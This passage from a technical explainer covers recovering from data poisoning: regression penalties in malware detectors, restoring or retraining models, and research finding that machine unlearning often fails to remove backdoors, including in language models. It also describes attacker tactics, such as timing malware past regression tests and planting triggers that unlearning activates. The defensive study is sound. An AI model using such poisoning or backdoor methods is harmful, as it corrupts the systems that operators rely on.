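To reduce them, Ghiani and colleagues penalize the new model during training for departing from the old model's outputs, with extra weight on files that the old model classified correctly. In one test on the neural network, the rate fell from 3.40% to 1.19%, while the share of malware detected fell only from 83.9% to 83.1%. On another data set, detection fell by nearly four percentage points.

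With fewer ordinary flips, an operator has a better chance of investigating each one. But the test counts only files in the test set that the old model classified correctly, so an attacker can avoid it by keeping a new malicious program private until after the update. The penalty can also preserve earlier poison, because in the main experiments the old model's wrong answers still had two thirds as much weight as its right ones.

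Regression tests are more useful against false flagging, where the target is often a well-known program. A vendor can keep a list of important harmless programs and refuse to release any update that flags one.

### Returning to an earlier model or retraining

The quickest way to undo a poisoned update is to restore an earlier model. This removes everything learned since, good and bad. It works only if the copy was saved before the first poisoning, which may have happened long before anyone noticed a problem. The task-to-task check for continual learners restores a copy automatically, but it looks back only two updates.

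Retraining without the suspect data keeps the honest examples and removes all influence of the excluded ones. It takes much more computing, and any poison that the operator has not identified goes back into the model. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024) found that retraining worked poorly when the operator had identified 80% or less of the poison, even with only 1% of the data set poisoned. At those rates, a set of 50,000 images would still contain at least 100 poisoned ones. Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, look beyond retraining for the same reason, since the remaining poison can reintroduce the trigger into the new model.

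### Whether unlearning removes poison

Machine unlearning is meant to make a model behave as if it had never been trained on certain examples, using a fraction of the compute that retraining would take. Some methods continue training on the remaining data. Others reverse gradient steps on the suspect examples or weaken the parameters those examples affected most.

In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods under favourable conditions. They gave each method the full set of poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computing used in the original training. No method consistently matched retraining.

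Results depended on the attack. An availability attack with 1,250 poisoned images lowered a CIFAR-10 model's accuracy to 69.6%. Continued training on clean images raised it to 86.7%, close to the 89.2% from retraining, while reversing gradient steps reduced the model to random guessing. Against targeted poison from *Witches' Brew*, continued training generally failed even though ordinary accuracy stayed high. Reversing gradient steps helped against this poison, but helped less on a language model.

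Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that poison moves a model further than ordinary examples do, and in directions that clean data do not affect. For example, suppose the toy detector has a second feature that is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The gradient for that feature's weight is (p − y) times the feature, so it is exactly zero for every clean file. Training on clean files can therefore repair the other weights without ever changing this one.

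Methods that use the poisoned examples directly can do better. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, one such method removed a simple backdoor with only 10% of the poison identified, but it did not help when the attacker had swapped labels between two classes. Schoepf and Foster built on this method and reduced the average accuracy lost to unlearning from 5.68 to 1.41 percentage points.

More recent work has not produced a reliable general method. *MUBox* (2025) found that success varied widely with the type of attack and its settings, even when the operator had identified the poison. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) states that existing methods deteriorate rapidly when the operator knows less than 80% of the poison. Researchers continue to propose new techniques for removing backdoors from language models, such as *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for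 Backdoor Removal* (2026). But *Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization* (2026) argues that removing a backdoor is weak evidence that a method works in general, because triggers usually have little in common with the rest of the data.

Attackers can also exploit unlearning. In *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (2025), the attacker plants a trigger along with other examples that counteract it. When the operator unlearns those other examples, the backdoor becomes active. *Hard to Forget* (2021) describes poison that slows later unlearning and can make it no faster than retraining.

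### Keeping records of where data came from

Each kind of recovery depends on records that the operator must start keeping before an attack.

| Recovery | Records needed | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | Dated copies of the model, and the arrival dates of its training data | The poison is older than the oldest copy |
| Retraining | Every training example, with its source, label history and arrival time | Unidentified poison stays in the data |
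| Unlearning | The suspect examples, and for many methods the remaining data too | The model keeps the poisoned behaviour |

For user feedback, a useful record would also include the account that submitted the rating and the model version that produced the answer. An operator who finds one poisoned rating can then look for others from the same source. This is harder if the attacker has spread the poisoned ratings over thousands of accounts.

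In collaborative training, *UTrace* (2024) tries to identify the participants responsible for a wrong answer by scoring how unlearning each participant's data affects that answer. The scores become less reliable when each participant holds only a little of the poison, although the method has detected backdoors spread over several participants' data.

Some systems deliberately avoid keeping training examples. A federated server never receives the participants' examples, and a continual learner may delete each task's data to protect privacy. Neither can later remove suspect examples and retrain unless the participants still have their data or the operator can collect it again. Otherwise, the most dependable option is to restore a model saved before the attack.
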